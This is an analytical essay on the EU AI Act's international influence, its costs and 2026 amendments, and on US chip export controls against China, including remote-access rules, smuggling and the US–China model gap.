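In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, published an analysis of what companies disclose about AI. It found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called this a Brussels effect that "is not yet broad-based", according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

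The foundation examined 2,973 companies. About 13% of them (386) publicly commit to a framework for governing AI, and 53% of those (205) cite the Act. The 47% of citing companies based outside the EU therefore number only about 96, or 3% of the sample, and about 34 of them are American.

Most of the sample also comes from outside the EU, which pushes the 47% up. In Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, only 676 of the 2,972 companies are from continental Europe. Even if all 676 were in the EU, 16% of EU companies would cite the Act, compared with 4% of the others. The true gap is wider, because the 676 include Swiss and Norwegian companies.

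These counts are rough. A language model searched the companies' public documents for explicit statements, and analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample. The search would miss a company that follows the Act without saying so. On the other hand, the foundation favoured large companies, which are more likely than small ones to have European customers. The earlier report also gives an unexplained figure of 28.7% alongside the 13%. If the higher figure were correct and the other shares stayed the same, the 96 companies would become about 210, or 7% of the sample.

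The Act looks more influential when compared with other frameworks. Among companies that commit to a framework, only 12% cite the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and 10% cite the main international standards. Companies that want a recognised outside reference are most likely to choose the Act, even though the US government opposes strict AI regulation.

Hajdari begins by saying that nearly half the companies that cite the Act are not legally required to follow it. This is probably wrong for many of them, because the Act also binds foreign companies that serve the European market, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out. Such companies may cite the Act simply because they have to obey it. The foundation's data do not show whether they also apply European rules to customers outside Europe, as a de facto Brussels effect would require.

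Citing a law also doesn't guarantee compliance. A few days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 of the required training-content summaries and thought another 20 were missing (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If that preliminary count is right, about a third of the models lacked a document that the law already required.

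Companies seem to do even less where they have more freedom. Only 12.4% of those in the July analysis had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. In the earlier report, 7% said they assessed AI's effects on human rights. Hajdari expected such assessments to become compulsory for high-risk systems in August 2026. The amended Act moves the date to 2 December 2027, and even then only some organisations that use these systems will have to carry out the assessments.

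Frontier developers provide the best evidence that European rules change products outside Europe. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted at least parts of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The tests they run under the code also benefit users in the United States, who get the same models. But OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, so it is unclear how much testing the EU has added.

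Companies can also treat the EU as a separate market. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article generally hopeful about the Act, notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from developers in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, but released them elsewhere.

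### Which countries have copied the Act

In 2025 CEPA, a Washington think tank that supports close ties between Europe and the United States, found that few countries had copied Europe's AI rules. Peru had adopted two laws that echoed the European model, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws, while Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia preferred lighter rules. Several more countries have passed AI laws since then, and Canada's attempt has failed.

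| Country | Position | Similarity to the EU's Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems, labels on AI content | No bans, and a maximum fine of about €21,000 |
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | Risk categories, checks on high-risk systems before use | Regulators and courts answer to the ruling party |
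| Japan | Law in full force since September 2025 | Shared language about trustworthy AI | No fines, and only a general duty to cooperate with the government |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | Risk categories and bans | More rights for the people affected |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Never became law |

South Korea is the most important case because it has a substantial AI industry that could have objected. CEPA describes South Korea's law as borrowing the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its heavy inspections before launch. Korean officials mostly act after a system is on the market. For a large company, the EU's maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is over 700 times South Korea's. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's threshold for extra safety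 duties on the largest models is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, so fewer models reach it.

A country can copy European law without aligning itself with Europe. Vietnam sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU does, but it has also signed the agreement founding WAICO, China's new AI organisation. In November 2025 Kazakhstan, which like Vietnam lacks independent courts, adopted a law with risk categories and a list of banned uses. These governments evidently found parts of the European model useful for controlling companies, and could adopt them without having to accept European limits on the state.

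Norway is a weaker example of imitation than it seems. It is bringing the Act into its own law because it takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), and the EU expects it to adopt the market's rules. Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, has chosen to implement the Council of Europe's convention through narrower changes to existing laws.

CEPA gives several reasons for the Act's limited appeal. Even EU lawyers struggle with a text that combines product-safety checks, rights assessments and voluntary codes. The EU also acted before the G7 and other international bodies had settled their own approaches. The Act requires companies to pay for much of their compliance before they can sell anything, while Britain and Japan let them release a product and correct it later. CEPA expects that a serious AI accident could still make the Act attractive to a government that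 needs a law quickly.

It is hard to establish why a country adopts rules like the EU's. A parliament that adopts risk categories may be following the EU, but it may also have taken the idea from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or from an older domestic bill. China wrote its own binding rules before the EU did, and there is no sign that it has copied the European protections against the state, which is the transfer that would matter most for rivalry.

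### Copying the safety law without the rights

Even if more countries copy the AI Act, the EU might not achieve what it wants. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act could become a global standard and still weaken the protection of rights, because its basic structure comes from product safety law.

Their explanation begins with the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its members have allowed it to, and protecting fundamental rights is not enough by itself to justify an EU law. But the EU has a general power to remove differences between national rules that obstruct the single market. Lawmakers therefore wrote the AI Act as a law about putting safe products on that market, and attached the protection of rights to it.

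In product safety, an engineer can estimate a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by its severity. This works well for a lift cable but less well for a harm that is small for each person and large for a group. Suppose hiring software marks down applicants who have taken time off to raise children, which lowers each one's chance of an interview by one percentage point. No individual could easily show a serious injury, but 50,000 such applicants would together lose about 500 interviews, and women would probably lose most of them.

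The Act requires developers to check their data for bias, so a careful developer might find this problem. But Almada and Radu point out that developers must turn abstract legal requirements into software largely by themselves. They may misinterpret a right and build software that repeats the mistake in every decision. Technical standards can guide them, but private bodies write those standards, usually with little public involvement.

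The side effect occurs when people outside the EU rely on this work. A bank in Santiago may buy software with a European certificate and assume that the software respects customers' rights. A foreign parliament could write stronger protections, since the limits on EU powers don't apply to it, but it may prefer to copy the European text if it lacks technical experts. Almada and Radu think harm is more likely to come through companies than through parliaments.

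They also criticise the EU's conduct in the Council of Europe. An early draft of the convention on AI started from human rights and applied its principles to all the systems it covered, which might have made up for some of the Act's weaknesses. The EU instead instructed its negotiators to seek a treaty compatible with the Act and closer to its risk-based approach.

Almada and Radu wrote before the EU formally adopted the Act. The final law includes some protections that belong more to rights law than to product safety, such as the right to an explanation of certain decisions. Brazil's bill goes further and gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to contest decisions and ask for human review, so a country can copy the Act without producing the side effect. South Korea fits their warning better because it adopted the category of risky systems but left out the bans. Nobody has yet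 compared how people in these countries fare when they complain about an AI decision, which would test the warning more directly.

### What the rules cost

The view that regulation holds Europe back owes much to Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. His report *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It also noted that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. These figures do not establish that the rules made the companies leave, since a founder may move to California because the investors are there.

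Studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, come closer to measuring an effect. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law began to apply in May 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6% and the average amount per deal fell 39.6%.

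The study uses American companies to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the GDPR. This works only if the law did not affect American companies too. If it led investors to move deals from Europe to America, the study overstates Europe's loss. Suppose each side starts with 100 deals and ten move. Europe then has 90 and America 110, so the comparison shows a relative fall of 18%, although Europe has lost only 10%. The study also covers only the first months under the GDPR, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would act.

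*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. This is strong evidence of a sudden change, but the loss to consumers is harder to measure because many of the lost apps had few users. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run. That estimate depends on the assumption that some of the apps nobody developed would have become very popular, and it leaves out the value of the privacy that users gained.

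*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR took effect, European companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their computing by 15% relative to similar American ones, as if data had become 20% more expensive. This study is the clearest evidence of how the law changed companies' behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they invented less. Some of the deleted data may have been of little use, and the law was partly meant to reduce data collection.

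Together these studies are good evidence that strict digital rules have economic costs. They are less useful for predicting the cost of the AI Act, because the GDPR affects almost any organisation that handles personal data, while the AI Act places its heaviest duties on a limited set of systems. Nobody can yet measure how the duties for high-risk systems affect investment, because no company has had to follow them.

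Cost forecasts vary widely. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, plus a few thousand euros to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, predicted that the rules would cost a total of €31 billion over five years. Researchers involved in the Commission's estimate replied that most AI would not count as high-risk and that many companies already took some of the required steps.

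An average also doesn't show how costs differ between companies. If a quality control system costs a developer €200,000 to set up, that expense is 0.01% of annual turnover for the Texan company in the earlier example, which has a turnover of €2 billion, but 10% for a start-up with €2 million. Rules with high fixed costs can therefore protect the large American companies that Europeans complain about.

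In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford replies to the critics by attributing Europe's weakness mainly to causes other than digital regulation. Start-ups face different languages and national laws when they expand across the EU. European capital markets provide less money for risky companies, bankruptcy laws are harsh on founders who fail, and the United States has been better at attracting talented immigrants. American technology companies were also far ahead before the GDPR existed.

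This timing shows that the GDPR did not create the gap, but the law could still make it harder to close. The earlier period was not free of regulation either, since Europe adopted a data protection directive in 1995, three years before Google was founded. Bradford compares economies that differ in many ways, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributes. Her method can show that other explanations are plausible and probably important, but it cannot rule out an effect of regulation, and the GDPR studies suggest there is one.

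Draghi and Bradford disagree less than their supporters do. Draghi also blames fragmented markets and a shortage of investment, and Bradford does not claim that every European rule is well designed. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (2025), from the data and AI industry association BDVA, likewise lists complex regulation among several barriers, including a lack of skills and Europe's many languages. For frontier AI, the timing supports Bradford's view, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, long after American developers had taken the lead.

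### Retreat or repair

The EU changed the Act before most of its rules took effect. The European Parliament passed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law entered into force on 27 July.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The regulation justifies the delay by noting that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made the burden "heavier than expected". Without the standards, companies would have had to guess how accurate or secure a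 system had to be.

Lawmakers also relaxed some duties. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. All small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler form of quality control, which reduces the fixed cost described above. Machinery will fall under its own safety law, and the Commission can add requirements for AI to that law.

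Other changes make the Act stricter. The Omnibus added a ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers also cut the grace period for marking synthetic content from six months to three, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement distributed by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Providers that judge their systems exempt from the high-risk rules must still register them, although the form is shorter.

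Those who see a retreat can point to the delay, the machinery exemption and the political pressure for competitiveness. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the Omnibus deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real". The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause.

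The text looks more like a repair than a retreat, since it keeps nearly all the high-risk categories and their main requirements. But the delay will have lasting effects, because the exemption for systems already on the market will now cover more of them. If developers release 900 new high-risk systems a year, an extra 16 months would exempt another 1,200, some perhaps for many years. Companies that prepared early also paid for work that their slower competitors could postpone, so fewer may prepare for the next deadline. If the EU moves the date again in 2027, the change will be much harder to describe as a repair.

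### What transfers to a rival state

The EU's rules apply to companies in rival states that sell to Europeans. Foreign governments can also copy the EU's risk categories, labels and documentation rules without changing their political systems. These parts of the European model transfer most easily because they regulate what companies sell, and most governments want some control over that.

European rules that protect people from the state spread much less easily than others, because they need courts that can overrule a ministry. The effect of a ban depends on the intentions of the government that adopts it, since a company can sell a system that is illegal in Europe to any country that wants it.

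The Act also leaves out the uses that rival states fear most. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so the EU had little room to regulate them. A French company could therefore build a system that selects targets for the army without carrying out any of the Act's tests. If it sold the same system to a civilian police force, the Act would apply to that use.

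The EU cannot offer the AI Act to China as a model for military restraint, because the Act contains no rules on military AI. Even if every country adopted the same text, it would not restrain military use. France may still regulate its army's AI under its own law, and international humanitarian law applies to AI weapons.

Control over access to the European market gives the EU no leverage over a rival government's own AI programme. The Commission can fine a company or keep its model out of the EU, but a Chinese army laboratory has no turnover and no European customers, and it doesn't need the EU's permission to train a model. If the EU closed its market to every Chinese AI company, some of them would lose money, but the laboratory would still have the chips to train its models.

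## Do chip export controls hold a rival back?

A laboratory run by the Chinese army may have no European customers, but it still needs chips, and the best ones rely on American designs, software or machinery. The US uses that reliance to slow a rival's AI development through export controls. The controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. It is harder to tell how much this has slowed the development of Chinese models, partly because the US has changed the controls so often that the effects of each version are difficult to separate.

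### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries or customers. BIS assesses AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot lower the chip's score by quoting its 8-bit speed instead.

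How much a licence requirement restricts chip exports depends on how officials review applications. They refuse nearly every application under a presumption of denial, grant nearly every one under a presumption of approval, and can do either under case-by-case review. The government can therefore let through many more chips, or far fewer, without changing which ones need a licence.

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule does, by treating a foreign-made item as American if American technology or tools went into making it. In 2023 BIS applied the rule worldwide to advanced chips for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023), so a Chinese company cannot avoid the controls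 by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS repeated this in May 2026 guidance (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

Controls on chipmaking tools limit what China can produce for itself. In 2023 BIS added equipment for making certain advanced chips, those labelled below 16 nanometres, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI processor with data. These measures work more slowly than a ban on finished chips because factories keep their existing machines.

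### From near-prohibition to licensed sales

The first broad controls, issued in October 2022, covered chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its predecessor but had a slower connection. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed from the test. It also limited performance density (total processing performance, or TPP, divided by chip area) so that customers could not get the same power from many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 against a main limit of 4,800.

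In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies could have bought chips freely, many other countries would have had a national cap, and licence applications for China would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and announced in May 2025 that it would not.

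In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100 but more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Exporters had to check their customers and could ship China no more than half as much of a product as they sold in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

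By May 2026 the administration had licensed the sale of almost 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. Many of these chips may never have arrived. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's weaker chips in 2025, and Singh wrote in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* in November 2026 that Nvidia had lost access to China's domestic market. Even so, the licences make it hard to treat the period since 2022 as a test of one policy.

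### Renting instead of buying

A developer in Hangzhou can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without the chip crossing a border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing as a service fell outside its rules because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore rented them, mostly in Southeast Asia.

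BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force three days later, restricts this practice. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or other places under a US arms embargo, or from Macau. Almost all shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.

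The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a significant volume as more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The number for Nvidia's newer B300 is 223. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

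Suppose a Malaysian company has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a developer in Hangzhou. That is about 11 million TPP, so the new control on renting does not apply. If the developer wants another 100, the company must first get a licence, even if the chips have been in the building for years. Putting the extra chips in a second building on the same network does not avoid this requirement, because linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The company's chip supplier must also ask who the company's customers are. If the company refuses to answer, BIS will presume the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

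At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to train models of different sizes. The figure for V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, is calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

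| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| A model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | About 390 days |
| The 500-billion-parameter model from the first section | 3 × 10²⁵ | Just over 3 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 53 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, because a chip can then perform twice as many operations with the same TPP. Even so, a Chinese company could not train a model as large as Grok 4 on a single rental below the threshold. It could train a model like V3, or test new ideas on a small scale.

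A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several independent data centres. To use them all for one large training run, it would probably have to link the sites, which would bring them over the limit, but it could serve customers or run separate experiments without linking them. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover chips in American data centres, since nobody has exported them. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, although chips bought for that purpose could also train a language model.

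BIS says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. A court might therefore narrow the rule. Even if the rule survives, the threshold only determines when a company must apply for a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, as it does for direct sales of H200s, so how much computing power China gets will depend on those decisions.

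### How much compute China has

In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reason to hide clusters built with restricted chips, so the 15% figure could easily be too low. China's share would probably be higher without the controls, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and the study does not show how much of the gap comes from the controls.

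The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expects China's computing power to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to grow by another 1.3 million in 2027. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that about 23% of the supply comes from abroad, and that renting would have provided about half of the growth in 2027. Computing power from abroad would therefore have grown from about 390,000 H100s at the end of 2026 to a little over a million a year later, roughly a third of China's total. If the new rule ended all of this renting and nothing replaced it, China would have the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2027 instead of three million.

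The rented chips alone could in principle train a model as large as Grok 4 in just over five weeks if one company controlled all of them and they sat on one network. But they are not all on one network, and several developers share them and also need them to serve customers and run experiments. A country can therefore have enough total computing power for a frontier model while none of its companies has enough in one place.

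Chinese companies will replace some of what they lose. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* warns that the rule could lead to a rush to smuggle chips from Malaysia into China. It also suggests that American companies could take over much of the capacity that Chinese customers have to give up. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop providing significant volumes to Chinese companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. This is early evidence that data centre operators take the rule seriously, although delayed contracts may still go ahead under a licence.

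### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that there was no evidence of anyone smuggling its chips to China. But on 3 December he told a Senate committee that, unfortunately, he believed people were smuggling computers that contained them. In March, American prosecutors had charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders, over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If all of that money went on servers at $40,000 per chip, the scheme would account for about 62,500 chips, or about 4% of the IFP's figure for China at the end of 2026.

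Washington has also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that it suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The case shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from legal business. Megaspeed also rented out computing power from chips in Southeast Asia, and until November nobody needed a licence to buy those chips for a data centre in Singapore. A developer in Beijing might have been using a Megaspeed chip in Malaysia over the internet, or one smuggled into China.

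Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Fist also works at the IFP, so this estimate and the IFP's figures on renting are not fully independent.

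SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is equivalent to more than a million H100s. This is hard to reconcile with the IFP's figures, which put the total inside China at only about 1.3 million H100s' worth, including Huawei's chips and those Nvidia sold legally. The two organisations may define restricted chips differently, or one of them may be badly wrong. If SemiAnalysis is right, enforcement has been much weaker than the IFP's total suggests.

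Singh cites a post on X in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. Even if this is true, it does not establish that the companies used smuggled chips, because they could have rented Blackwells in another country.

### The chips that China makes

Chinese factories cannot yet make up for the chips that the controls keep out. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's H100, so 600,000 would equal about 450,000 H100s by that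 measure. Nvidia's B300 has more than four times the TPP of a 910C.

Part of Huawei's earlier supply came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Intermediaries ordered large numbers of processors, which then went into Huawei's chips. BIS has since made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories, and the November rule removed some of the remaining ways for a factory to treat their chips as uncontrolled. In China, Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

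TPP also leaves out software. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, but that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software for training. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia's. If V5 succeeds, it will show that a leading Chinese developer can train models without American chips, which matters more than another rise in Huawei's output.

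Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. This is probably the Ascend 960. According to the plan Huawei published in 2025, the 960 should have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000, almost the same as the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. Huawei can partly make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, but this uses more electricity and requires Huawei to make enough chips.

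### How far behind Chinese models are

The main estimates put Chinese models months behind American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in its own report on the model. The US government has a reason to find a large gap because it wants its export controls to work, while DeepSeek has a reason to claim a small one. Tests with unpublished questions are more reliable here because developers cannot train their models on the answers.

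Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open models, which anybody can download, and closed models at four to eight months. That range doesn't confirm Epoch AI's finding, because the institute compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones.

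The gap between open and closed models is easy to confuse with the gap between China and the frontier, because most of the best open models are now Chinese. In 2023 and 2024 the American company Meta released many of the leading open models, so their lag was weak evidence of how far behind China was. Even now, a Chinese company may have a closed model that is better than any it gives away. If an American developer released its best model for download, the gap between open and closed models would disappear, but China would be no closer to the frontier.

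These estimates also compare only released models. If an American developer is holding back a stronger model for testing, the real gap is larger than the public one, but a Chinese developer may be holding one back too. The estimates are quickly going out of date. Singh describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap between open models and the leading American closed ones.

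### What the gap would be without controls

The gap between Chinese and American models can't by itself show whether export controls work, because nobody can see what China would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. If Chinese models are eight months behind, a critic can say that four years of controls have failed because eight months is too short to make much difference, and a supporter can answer that the gap would have been two months without them.

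Even strong controls might produce only a short gap. Suppose that effective compute, which is a developer's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows tenfold each year at the frontier. A rival with equally good methods is then twelve months behind if it has a tenth of the leader's chips, and less than six months behind if it has a third. Controls drastic enough to cut a rival from a third to a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore add only about six months to its lag. The growth rate is an assumption, but Epoch's separate estimates for computing power and algorithms suggest that it is the right order of magnitude.

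The same cut would also limit how much the rival could use its models, which a comparison of its best model does not measure. With 70% fewer chips, it could serve 70% fewer users with the same model, or run 70% fewer copies of an AI system that does research. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, this loss could eventually matter more than the six months.

Copying and funding also affect the gap. Chinese developers read American research, and some distil American models, which takes much less computing power than discovering everything independently. If this copying keeps them close to the frontier, a small gap does not mean they have enough chips. American companies have also had more money to spend, so part of the gap would probably exist without controls.

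The timing also makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese developers would manage under the stricter rule that followed. For much of the time since then, they could also legally rent chips instead of buying them.

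The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that the shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in seeing the ban lifted, but other companies have signed rental contracts abroad lasting several years, which they would have less reason to do if chips at home were good enough and easy to get. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also cites an ABC News report that several Chinese laboratories are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. The November rule's deadline for current providers is in February, so the rule cannot yet have removed much of the laboratories' existing capacity. They may therefore be planning for a shortage that has only begun.

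### Whether controls make China independent sooner

The main objection to export controls, raised by advocates of selling, is that buyers who are refused American chips will fund alternatives. In China the main beneficiary is Huawei. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Huawei's AI chips. The controls left them with fewer other suppliers, and as Huawei's customers they now fund its next chip, report faults and write software for its chips.

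Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted independence anyway. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to replace foreign components with domestic ones. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy it. On this view, Beijing would have shut out American suppliers once it no longer needed their chips.

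The reply is convincing about what the government wanted but less so about what companies did. China's leaders had favoured domestic chips for years, but its developers kept buying Nvidia's. By the time Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20, the United States had cut off better chips twice and briefly stopped sales of the H20 itself. The officials may have been following a long-standing plan or acting on what they had learned from the American controls.

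Both sides can be right over different periods. Suppose that without controls China would import the equivalent of a million H100s each year and make another 300,000 in the first year, with domestic output growing by 30% a year. Under a complete ban it imports nothing, but its own output grows by 80% a year because every customer has to buy Chinese chips. China then gets fewer new chips in each of the first three years and more from the fourth, and its total stock catches up in the sixth. If controls on chipmaking tools hold the growth of domestic output to 50% a year, the ban keeps China's annual supply lower for five years instead of three.

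These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who expects decisive advances in AI within three years may favour controls that someone with a longer horizon would oppose. They also show why controls on chips depend on controls on chipmaking machines. If China couldn't buy finished chips but could buy the best machines for making them, its factories would have a protected market and the means to supply it. Frequent changes of policy may be worse than either steady denial or steady sales, because bans encourage Chinese buyers to switch to domestic chips and relaxations give them American chips to use during the switch.

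### Data that would help settle the question

A reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies own and rent, by type and location, would show whether the IFP or SemiAnalysis is closer to the truth. Rental prices would also help, because if controls make chips scarce in China, renting the same chip should cost more there than in the United States. In 2024 the Financial Times found that some small Chinese providers charged less than American ones for servers with Nvidia's older A100 chips. This suggests that A100s were not scarce in China, but it is weak evidence about the newer chips that frontier training needs.

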